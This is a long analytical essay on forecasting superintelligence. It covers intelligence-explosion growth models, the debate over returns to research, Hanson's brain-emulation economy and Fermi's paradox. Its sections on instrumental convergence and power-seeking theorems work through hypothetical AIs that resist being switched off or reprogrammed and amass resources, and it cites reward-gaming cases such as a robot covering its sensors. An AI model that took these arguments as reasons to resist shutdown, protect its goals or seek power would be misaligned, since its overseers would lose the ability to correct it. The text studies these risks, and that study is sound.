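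An author can also reject the fourth premise. In a scenario Yudkowsky called "The Pause", one group uses advanced nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, to gain control of the world and then confiscates other advanced technology for a thousand years. A future in which robots stay at human level for centuries is consistent if such an authority exists. Otherwise, the author has to assume that AI research becomes so difficult that even tireless machines make hardly any progress.

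### Default assumptions

In 1998 Yudkowsky argued that nearly every feature of ordinary life needs the same kind of questioning. People who ask how the Singularity will alter our world start with the present, change one thing and leave everything else alone. He called what they leave alone "default assumptions". Each describes something that is normal today because of a long chain of causes, which eventually leads back to evolution, to the macroscopic laws of physics (those that describe objects large enough to see), or to game theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. He believed that superintelligence would end the influence of all three.

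People evolved to enjoy chocolate because a liking for sugar and fat helped their ancestors survive, and somebody who redesigned their own mind would no longer have that reason to keep the taste. Yudkowsky called it wishful thinking when futurists expected their future selves to enjoy chocolate. On physics, he argued that a basketball in flight uses an astronomical number of particles to trace one simple curve, so a superintelligence would turn the matter into computers and simulate the ball. Game theory would matter much less if only one agent were left or nothing were scarce.

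The argument is weakest where it assumes that when a cause disappears, its effects will too. For example, parts of the A5 in England follow a road that Roman engineers built for an army that left around 410. The road outlasted the army because people went on using it and nobody had a reason to dig it up. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could rebuild things as easily as it could alter them, so it would keep only what it would have invented anyway.

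But being easy isn't a reason to rebuild. Whether a superintelligence would rebuild depends on what it wants, and Yudkowsky later changed his mind about this. In 1998 he expected any goals that people programmed into an AI to fade as it became more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he held that minds could have almost any goal and would mostly keep it. If so, a superintelligence that wanted to preserve towns, basketball and chocolate could preserve them.

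Yudkowsky's argument is more useful as a way to test each part of a scenario, by asking what causes it today and whether that cause would still exist. Suppose an author imagines that machines do all paid work and that people still commute to offices every morning. People commute today because employers need their labour, but in this scenario employers no longer need it. The author has to supply another explanation, such as a law that requires commuting. Yudkowsky suggested imagining that you have to explain your argument to an AI with no preconceptions, which can't fill in the gaps from experience of human life.

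### How one number changes the future

Whether machines could stay near the human level for centuries depends largely on how quickly improvements become harder to find. A simple equation isolates that assumption:

dI/dt = I^a

Here *I* is the intelligence of the best machines, and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. The exponent *a* describes the returns on intelligence. If *a* is 1, machines that are twice as intelligent improve twice as fast. If *a* is below 1, they improve less than twice as fast, and if it is above 1, more than twice as fast. Starting from *I* = 1, the solution is e^t if *a* is 1, and otherwise

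I(t) = [1 + (1 − a)t]^(1/(1 − a)).

| Time | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With *a* = 0.5, intelligence keeps growing, but the tenth doubling takes about 23 times as long as the first, so people would have more and more time to adjust. With *a* = 1.5, the machines are only four times as intelligent halfway to the moment of divergence as they were at the start, and almost all of the growth comes at the end. A society that waited for dramatic changes before preparing would have very little time left.

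The equation doesn't determine how long a unit of time is. If it is a century, then intelligence takes a hundred years to reach 4, even with *a* = 1.5. The numbers also depend on how we measure intelligence, which has no natural unit. If one researcher's scale is the square of another's, the first will report 16 where the second reports 4, though both will agree about whether and when growth diverges.

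Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines equations of this kind, which economists have recently used to model self-improving AI. It suggests treating the point of divergence as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. Benford made much the same point in 1998, writing that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. For example, growth at the rate I^1.5 − I^2.5/K levels off at *K*. If *K* is 2, there is hardly an explosion. If *K* is a million, the curve follows the explosive one for most of the way, and people would notice little difference until the machines were far more intelligent than they were.

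Ord also showed that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. If dI/dt = I log I and *I* starts at about 2.7, it reaches about 1,600 at time 2 and about 530 million at time 3, but it stays finite at every later time. So evidence that progress is speeding up is not enough to show that it would become infinite at some finite time.

His main concern was the *generation time*, the time it takes one AI to produce a better one. If each generation takes at least three months, a decade can include no more than 40 generations, so intelligence will still be finite at the end of it, however large each improvement is. Intelligence can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Suppose the first generation takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit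 into two years. Real machines couldn't do this, because testing a new design or building a chip takes some minimum time.

Generation time also matters when nothing diverges. Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. A forecaster who knows how large each improvement in AI will be, but not how long it takes, can't tell whether people will have years to react or only days.

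### The case for low returns

Hanson argued in 1998 that becoming smarter gets harder as you go. Some people had imagined an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter, then uses its extra ability to do the same again in less time. They assumed the task stays equally hard. But teachers teach the most valuable ideas first, so further schooling eventually adds less to a student's productivity. Average scores on intelligence tests rose steadily through the twentieth century without speeding up. Computers made engineers more capable for decades, but Moore's law didn't speed up, because chips became harder to design.

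In reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody in these examples could use the gains to build a better brain. People have produced all known technology with brains of essentially the same design, while an AI could use its discoveries to improve the algorithms it thinks with. He also concluded that no single law of returns covers every case. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only steady gains in rating, but evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. His reply weakens Hanson's case but doesn't refute it, because engineers did use better computers to design better computers, and progress still did not accelerate. It remains unclear whether progress would have accelerated if the computers had also replaced the engineers.

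Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, and that change would come gradually even if the first superintelligence appeared suddenly.

A superintelligent program might not stay rare, which is a difficulty for More. If its owner can copy it, there could be as many such minds as the available computers can run, and More agreed that millions of fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". Vinge, replying to Benford, thought that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people they left behind. But somebody has to build the first of that infrastructure, probably with human suppliers, so the delays More described would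 apply at least at first.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed recent case for low returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that advocates need very strong evidence that growth will continue until machines surpass us as far as we surpass mice. Fast growth often ends. For example, a well-known 1960 model that fitted past population growth predicted an infinite human population by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion.

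Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and manufacturers kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argued that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the problems are hard regardless of who works on them.

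The chip example also suggests a reply. Chips kept improving because the research effort grew as fast as the difficulty. If AI systems do the research, better AI increases the research effort, so the outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster. Thorstad also accepted that falling productivity may not be a serious obstacle to progress that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. This matters because Vinge's claim requires only minds clearly better than ours, not minds as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

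Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing power has brought at most linear gains in performance, as in the ratings of chess programs. But chess ratings are logarithmic. In the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is the time horizon that METR, a non-profit, uses to evaluate AI. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and it has doubled every four to seven months. This answers his challenge about measurement, but it doesn't show that the trend would continue if computing power and research spending stopped growing.

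Thorstad also expected scarce resources and the laws of physics to slow growth, and he warned of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. An AI laboratory could automate most of its research and still have to wait for people to do the rest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built such bottlenecks into a model of AI research. The model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a given computer can do on those tasks. It holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited computing power can multiply research output by at most

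(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. If it can't make up for it at all, σ is 0, and automating 90% of the tasks gives Thorstad's factor of ten. With the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the limit is about 370. Each newly automated task raises it further, so an explosion can occur in this model even though AI never learns to do everything.

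An explosion requires each doubling of the total research done so far to more than double both efficiency and the limit set by the remaining human tasks. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the limit, but the plausible ranges for both extend well below one. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training new systems and running experiments, so this figure is not the probability of a Singularity. Still, it suggests that bottlenecks are not decisive by themselves. Progress in efficiency is worth measuring because the outcome depended heavily on it. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

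In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the main delay in AI's economic effects occurs outside the laboratory. They distinguished between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Each stage takes time, and the last depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take similarly long to transform the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

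In 1998 Vinge expected new technologies to be so superior and easy to install that owners would have to abandon even huge investments in old ones. Chatbots fit this description, since they run on phones that people already own, but a new way of running a hospital does not. A better reply is that slow adoption elsewhere need not slow AI research. A laboratory can use its own product the day it is ready, and Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report faster research as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that developers must learn much of what they need to know from real use, as the makers of self-driving cars found on public roads. If they are right, a laboratory might have extremely capable systems for years while most workplaces changed little.

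### Porter's scenario matrix

All of these disputes concern background assumptions. Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commentators, suggested keeping track of them by collecting every scenario one can find, including those without a Singularity, and identifying the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption becomes a question, and each question gets its own axis in a table. Each cell then represents one combination of answers, and an empty cell is a kind of future that nobody has worked out yet.

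A full matrix soon becomes unmanageable, because ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 cells. Three of the questions above give only eight cells: whether returns on AI research stay high, whether some authority enforces a limit on how intelligent machines may become, and whether AI spreads through the economy quickly.

| Returns and limits | AI spreads slowly | AI spreads quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Low returns, no enforced limit | Human-level machines change one occupation at a time, over generations | More's Surge: rapid growth, with machines not far above people |
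| Low returns, enforced limit | Little changes, and the limit hardly matters | Human-level machines are everywhere, and an authority bans a step that few could take |
| High returns, no enforced limit | Superhuman minds exist in a few laboratories while daily life outside looks familiar | Vinge's Singularity |
| High returns, enforced limit | A few licensed users keep human-level machines for centuries | Human-level machines are everywhere, and an authority stops all of them from improving |

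The consistency test can rule out or shorten some of these futures. If returns are high, there is no limit and spread is slow, the superhuman minds might be able to remove the causes of the delay, for example by redesigning factories and training staff. That future could last for some years but probably not for centuries. If returns are high, a limit is enforced and spread is quick, the authority has to police every owner of a capable machine, and one successful cheat might break the limit. An author who wants this future to last has to explain how the authority would catch every cheat.

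The matrix also shows which disagreements matter. Somebody who expects low returns and somebody who expects high returns with a strictly enforced limit may both predict human-level machines in 2150. But the second person thinks this outcome depends on an authority that enforces the limit, so the two will disagree about whether to pay for one.

### When an "if" turns into a fact

In *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the whole practice of reasoning from imagined technologies. He argued that such reasoning tends to start with the claim that *if* some technology arrives, it will have a certain consequence that needs attention now. As the discussion moves on to the consequence, people forget the "if" and treat a mere possibility as something on its way.

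Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, criticized the worry that doctors would routinely tell patients about coming diseases that nobody could cure. Small devices can now make many measurements on a single drop of blood, and the people who worried assumed that this technology would progress as computer chips had. But doctors already had more measurements than they could use, and better predictions would require great advances in biology. Nordmann complained that such debates draw attention away from problems that technology is causing today.

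An argument that rules out human-run galactic empires can easily leave readers thinking that superhuman minds are certain to arrive, although it only assumed that people could build them. One remedy is to give each assumption a probability. Suppose a reader gives high returns a probability of 50%, no enforced limit 60% if returns are high, and quick spread 30% if both of those hold. Vinge's Singularity then has a probability of 9%. The reader can't treat it as settled, but may still think 9% is high enough to plan for.

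Refusing to speculate about AI still leaves a plan dependent on assumptions about it. A government that plans pensions for 2070 expecting that people will still do most of the work is also guessing about AI, and it is more likely to forget that it has made a guess.

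## What goals, selection and competition let us predict

An observer who knows what a superintelligence wants can often predict what it will achieve without following its reasoning. Nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would want, so some forecasters try to predict its goals from the people who will build it. Others look for things that almost any goal would require, or argue that competition will shape what superintelligences do, whatever their initial goals.

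### The track hypothesis

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence's goals may be foreseeable. People will create it, so they should be able to influence its values, and its technology will then let it make the world conform to them. To predict the world after the Singularity, we would mainly have to work out what the superintelligence's builders will value.

Bostrom thought the list of candidate values might be fairly short, because it would include only those that many of the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each value defines an end state in which matter is arranged to contain as much of that value as possible. He called this the *track hypothesis* because once events were on one of these courses, they would follow it to its end state.

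He added that a serious mistake could give the superintelligence values that nobody intended. Even if we knew its values, we might not be able to calculate which arrangement of matter would maximise them. If we knew that it aimed to maximise pleasure, for example, we would still have to find out whether one enormous mind or a trillion small ones would feel more pleasure.

The forecast can also be very sensitive to small errors about values. Suppose a superintelligence divides all the matter it controls between two uses, in shares *x* and *y*. If it values the result at 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*, it will devote everything to the first use. If the weights are swapped, it will devote everything to the second, so a forecaster who gets each weight wrong by two percentage points can predict the opposite outcome. But if each further unit adds less value than the last, as in 0.51 ln *x* + 0.49 ln *y*, the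 superintelligence will split the matter 51 to 49, and the same error will change the predicted shares by only two percentage points. So we need to know how much more of a thing the builders would want once they had plenty of it, which they may not know themselves.

Bostrom regarded unintended values as the result of a mistake, but researchers have found such mistakes easy to make. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

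Thorstad doubts that these failures would grow into catastrophic ones, since many of the examples involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its refusal is good evidence that the model can recognise the objection, but weaker evidence of what a system would do when pursuing a target on its own. A forecaster who relies on the track hypothesis has to predict both what the builders want and how training will turn out.

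### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom thought a superintelligence with the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into park benches was plausible, except that it is hard to imagine why anyone would build it. He later called the general idea the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent has for its own sake).

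The usual argument is that intelligence, in this sense, is skill at working out what leads to what. Someone good at planning routes can use that skill to get a patient to hospital or to escape after robbing a bank. Some philosophers reply that a mind that fully understood morality would be moved by it. If they are right, very intelligent minds might share some goals. But a confidence trickster can understand exactly why his victim should not trust him and still want the money, so anyone who gives this reply has to explain why a superintelligence could not be like him.

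Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it does not show that an AI's goals will be random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want. It may also have no desires at all. Orthogonality mainly means that we can't infer either kindness or cruelty from a mind's great intelligence.

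### Two machines and one plan

Even if we can't predict an agent's final goal, we may be able to predict some of the means it will choose. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would all try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name *instrumental convergence*.

Consider two AIs that each control one machine for ten years. The first wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and the second wants to restore as many coral reefs as possible. In a year, a machine can either do one unit of this work, which is a billion digits or one reef, or build another machine like itself. An AI that starts on its goal immediately will finish ten units. If all its machines spend the first *k* years building copies, it will have 2^*k* machines and finish

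(10 − *k*) × 2^*k*

units. With eight years of building, that is 2 × 256, or 512 units. Both AIs should therefore spend most of the decade building machines, and during that time a spectator might be unable to tell which of them cared about reefs.

The other shared aims follow in the same way. If the owner switches everything off after five years, both AIs end up with nothing, so both have a reason to prevent it. If somebody reprograms the first AI in the eighth year to care about reefs, it will calculate no digits, so it has a reason to resist.

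The formula also shows where convergence stops. If the AIs have only two years, they gain nothing by building more machines first. An AI that wants only ten reefs in ten years can start work at once, though it might build a spare machine in case one breaks. How much people should worry depends on the number of machines. People could probably live alongside 256, but an AI with forty years would aim for about 275 billion, which would need metal, energy and land that people also want.

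### What follows from complete ignorance of the goal

Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will try to get it. Bostrom conflated the two, but only the second predicts behaviour. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take.

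Gallow tested it on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He assigned every complete way the world could go a random number for how much Sia would like it. The numbers are independent, and no outcome is favoured in advance. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow proved that she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if only one would bring her vast resources.

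Biases appear when Sia has more than two acts to choose from, or can make further choices later. Gallow found three.

- **Acts that leave less to chance.** If *P* is the probability of each outcome given an act, the spread in how much Sia might value that act is proportional to √(Σ*P*²). This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss. An average of several outcomes is rarely extreme, so the certain act is more often the best of the options, and also more often the worst.
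- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and get *a*. Two of the three possible results require her to keep them. If each is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep her desires two times out of three.
- **Having more choices later.** If someone offers Sia five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one, there is only a one-in-five chance that she likes the first prize best. She will probably wait.

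An agent can prefer more choices without preferring to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if she lives. All else being equal, she will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. A world without people might also give her fewer decisions to make, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. When a commenter asked about plans to seek power, Gallow answered that two of the biases conflict, because more plans begin by seeking power but those plans leave more to chance. He did not know which effect would be stronger.

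Gallow's results depend heavily on the assumption that Sia's desires are independent. Knowing how much she likes a world with a thousand reefs doesn't help us predict how much she would like one with a thousand and one, so there is nothing she simply wants more of. The AIs in the example above do want more of something, and resources help with nearly any goal like that. Companies want more sales or more solved problems, so they are likely to give their systems such goals. Gallow has a strong case that convergence on resources does not follow from complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but it may still follow from a modest guess about what kind of goals they are.

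### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad's main objection is that even if many agents will seek some power, it doesn't follow that they will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a takeover, we need a reason to think that the AI would care very little about anything the takeover would destroy.

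Several researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, compares options by counting how many arrangements of rewards make each one best. In a simplified version, an agent can switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so a patient agent would usually avoid switching itself off. More generally, an option that keeps more possibilities open is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as one that keeps fewer.

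Thorstad replies by replacing the switched-off state with Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, there are twelve final results, and the highest reward is in Dreamland in five-sixths of the possible reward orderings. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to remove. A defender of the theorem might answer that a sophisticated agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but if it is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument about switching off also fails.

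An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that designers do not choose rewards at random, and we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make. These are good objections to the theorem, but they do not affect the example of the two AIs, which starts from particular goals rather than counting possible ones.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help us predict much, because we can't always say which option brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, control of a shipping company is worth more than control of a laboratory to an agent that wants to move grain, and less to one that wants to cure malaria. But he concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of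 absolute or nearly absolute power. Control of everything includes both the company and the laboratory. If Tarsney is right, the failure of today's AI systems to seek power would be little evidence of how a system that could realistically take over would behave.

Gallow considered goal protection the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to protect their goals. A student who stops wanting to be a doctor is not irrational to leave medical school, since she no longer has the goal that the training served. The argument is less convincing when an agent can see a change coming. If an AI learns today that its owner will replace its goal tomorrow, it still has the goal today, and preventing the change would help achieve it.

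### Copied brains and the price of labour

Economists can often predict a market without knowing what the people in it are thinking. If bread costs a pound to make and anyone can open a bakery, it will not sell for ten pounds for long, whether the bakers are greedy or generous. Hanson expects the same of competing posthumans. Those who charge too much lose business to those who charge less, so supply and demand should still govern prices even if we can't understand how the traders think.

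His fullest attempt to apply this is *The Age of Em* (2016), about a society of brain emulations, or "ems". To make an em, technicians would scan a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, and then simulate it on a computer. If the simulation were accurate, it would respond as the original person would. Hanson concentrates on an early period in which nobody knows how to merge ems or mix their parts. These ems are people who can think faster than we do and whose owners can copy them cheaply.

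This assumption lets him use what social scientists already know about people. It also limits what the book can show about Vinge's claim, because fast copies of human minds have what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Even a perfect forecast of their economy would not show that we can predict what qualitatively better minds than ours would do.

Hanson had already used the same assumption in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, to predict that wages would fall to roughly what it costs to keep a machine running. Suppose an emulated accountant costs a dollar an hour in hardware and electricity and earns twenty. Owners can profit by making more copies until there are so many accountants that each earns about a dollar an hour. Human workers could not live on that, so Hanson expected people to live off their property instead. If they owned land or businesses that supply machines,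 their wealth would grow as fast as the economy.

He also predicted that most workers would be copies of a few people. Scanning a brain would be expensive but copying the scan would be cheap, so investors would look for the most flexible, cooperative and productive minds and copy those. If docile minds were the most productive, there might be trillions of copies of each of a few docile people.

Such minds could come to dominate even if they were rare at first. If one em in a thousand accepted copying at subsistence wages, and this group doubled every month while the rest did not multiply, the willing ems would be just over half the population after ten months and 99.9% of it after twenty. An abstract by Hanson in *The Economics of Science Fiction* predicts that most uploads, another name for ems, would value life even when it was hard or short. He inferred this from which minds would be copied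 most, so he did not need to know what the first uploads wanted.

The 2008 article also forecasts economic growth. Hanson estimated that the human population doubled every quarter of a million years among hunters, that farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and that industry cut the economy's doubling time to about 15 years. If another jump of similar size occurred, he wrote, the economy would double in a week to a month. But his own figures, a speedup of between 60 and 250 times, give three weeks to three months. This forecast has less support than his wage forecast because it extrapolates from two earlier jumps, while the wage forecast has a mechanism that people can examine.

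### Where the economic forecast could fail

One objection is that the world of the ems may never come about. Engineers have built very capable AI systems by training them on data, while nobody has emulated a human brain. If human-level AI comes first, Hanson's claims about how ems would gossip, fall in love and form communities lose their basis. The wage forecast is more robust because it requires only that machines can do the same work as people and that copies are cheap.

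According to Hanson, Vinge praised the 2008 article for its "spectacular insights" but worried that weirdness "necessarily leaks" into its later part. In a 1996 essay, Vinge imagined a worldwide network of machine minds with no fixed boundaries. Large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller ones. The losers in a competition would still contribute, just as bacteria pass useful genes to one another and a failed company's knowledge survives elsewhere.

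Supply and demand are hard to apply to a world where minds can merge. A wage is a payment from one party to another, and it is unclear what it would mean if the two might soon be a single mind. Hanson avoids this problem by considering a period before anyone can merge minds. But if merging made minds more productive, the first firm to learn how would gain an advantage over its rivals, so the competition his forecast relies on might also end that period.

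The prediction that people would live comfortably on their property is also weak because it assumes that ems would respect property rights even when humans were a small, rich minority. Hanson thought war unlikely if machines were well integrated into the economy, and pointed out that we do not fear that short people will murder the tall in their sleep. But short people do not work for subsistence wages while the tall own nearly everything. The wage argument does not settle whether ems would tolerate such an arrangement, which is a political question.

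### One ruler or many competitors

If a single agent controlled everything, these economic predictions would no longer hold. It could decide how many copies of each mind to make, so no competition would push wages down or favour docile workers. Game theory might also have little left to describe, as Yudkowsky expected. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several independent competitors. His track hypothesis fits a single ruler best, because nobody else could push events off the track.

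With many competitors, the builders' values matter less. An AI built to give away half of what it earns could lose ground to rivals that reinvest everything. The track hypothesis depends on the first superintelligence keeping its values and its power, while Hanson's forecast depends on nobody having enough power to stop the competition, so the two are unlikely to both predict the same world well.

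In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Hanson described what it would take to fix our successors' values in advance. Either every team building AI would have to agree to use good values, or the first team to succeed would have to use them and then stop all the others. He doubted this was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power it would require. He compared it to parents wanting so much control over their children's beliefs that the children could never question them. In a response published with the comment, a critic objected that calling a machine our descendant does not make it like one, since we could also call a nuclear weapon our child.

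Hanson's condition is useful for forecasting because one developer's lead over its rivals is evidence about which kind of prediction to trust. A one-week lead might be enough for a single system to take control if takeoff lasts a day, but it would matter little if takeoff lasts ten years. In the slower case, economic predictions would be more likely to hold.

### The colonisation wave and the silent sky

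Convergence and competition both support Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. An AI that wants to calculate more digits of π can use the matter around other stars to do so. If a thousand agents are free to act and only one expands, that one will eventually control most of the territory. The prediction is weakest for a single ruler with modest wants, which might stay at home and stop everybody else from leaving.

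The prediction also assumes that machines can survive the journey, slow down at the other end, and build more machines from what they find there. The basic idea doesn't require near-light speed. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If other civilisations had built superintelligences long ago, we might expect to find their machines here already. The absence of any sign of them is known as Fermi's paradox.

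How much this counts against Bostrom depends on how many such civilisations there have been. Let *N* be the number that built a superintelligence early enough and near enough for a wave to have reached us, and let *p* be the probability that each one started a wave. If the cases are independent, the probability that none has arrived is

(1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *N* is 100 and *p* is one half, this probability is less than one in 10^30, so Bostrom would almost certainly be wrong. If *N* is zero, the probability is one whatever *p* is, and we can infer nothing from the empty sky about what a superintelligence would do. Astronomers do not know *N*, so the empty sky only makes it unlikely that superintelligences are both common and expansive.

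Telescopes would be of limited help, because we can see a civilisation's expansion from a distance only after its light has reached us and before its machines have. If we ignore the expansion of the universe and assume that civilisations are spread evenly through space and all began to expand at the same time, we can estimate how many are in that window. If they expand at half the speed of light, about 88% of the ones whose light has reached us are still on their way. At 99% of the speed of light, only about 3% are. The rest have already arrived, and there may be no observers like us left in the places they reached.

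Vinge suggested in 1993 that other civilisations might have passed through their own Singularities and become so strange that we cannot interact with them. This would explain why we see no sign of them without making superintelligence rare, but all of them would have to be strange in ways that leave the stars and planets looking untouched. His own reply to Nielsen, that lesser superhumans might stay behind, weakens this explanation, because a single civilisation with an ordinary demand for energy and matter could fill the galaxy.

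By 1998 he thought that self-destruction with weapons of mass destruction would explain the paradox better than the Singularity would. A civilisation that destroys itself in a nuclear war leaves nobody to colonise the galaxy, but a superintelligence that destroyed its creators could still colonise it.

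## Imagining a superintelligence as magic with human motives

To forecast what a superintelligence will do, we need some idea of what it wants and what it can do. People who lack these ideas often take them from old stories, and in doing so they usually make two separate errors. One is to imagine that the machine's power has no mechanism or limit, so that it can do whatever the story requires. The other is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human motives, feelings or ways of thinking to something without evidence that it has them.

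A story can contain either error alone. A robot butler that sulks when nobody thanks it has human feelings but ordinary powers. A computer with no particular feelings might have the magical power to work out how to reverse ageing in an afternoon, without a single experiment.

Some familiar figures combine magical power with human motives. The genie of folklore can build a palace overnight, and it often enjoys making its master regret the wish. The jealous god knows everything, wants worship and punishes people who withhold it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a robot says it wants no master and would rather be master over others, and the robots later kill every human but one. Čapek at least explained their power, since people had built robots in huge numbers and armed them. Many later stories give no such explanation when a single computer wakes up, takes offence and controls every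 weapon on Earth within a day.

The two errors also make each other harder to notice. A resentful servant seldom destroys a household, because servants need wages, fear the police and have to sleep. With unlimited power, the servant would have none of these constraints, and resentment alone would determine what happens. A forecast about such a machine therefore rests entirely on a guess about its feelings. Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* describes a similar habit of crediting AI with "super" versions of traits we see in ourselves, such as self-awareness, without a proper theory of what those traits are.

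### Why human motives come so easily to mind

In an experiment published in 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short animated film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, and viewers commonly took the large triangle for a bully.

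The shapes had no faces or voices, so the students must have relied on movement, such as one shape following another. Software that holds a conversation gives people far more cues.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a chapter written for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. It suggests that people can imagine a nonhuman being as having human limits even when they believe it has no such limits. The subjects firmly believed that God can be in many places and attend to many events at once. They then read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they implied that God was in one place and did one thing after another.

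Another group read the same stories told about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors and effectors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They also imagined Uncomp as human-like, though less so than the first group had imagined God. As Yudkowsky describes it, the experiment concerned how people picture a superior mind's attention and location. It shows that people's stated beliefs are a poor guide to what they imagine, but not that they would give Uncomp human motives.

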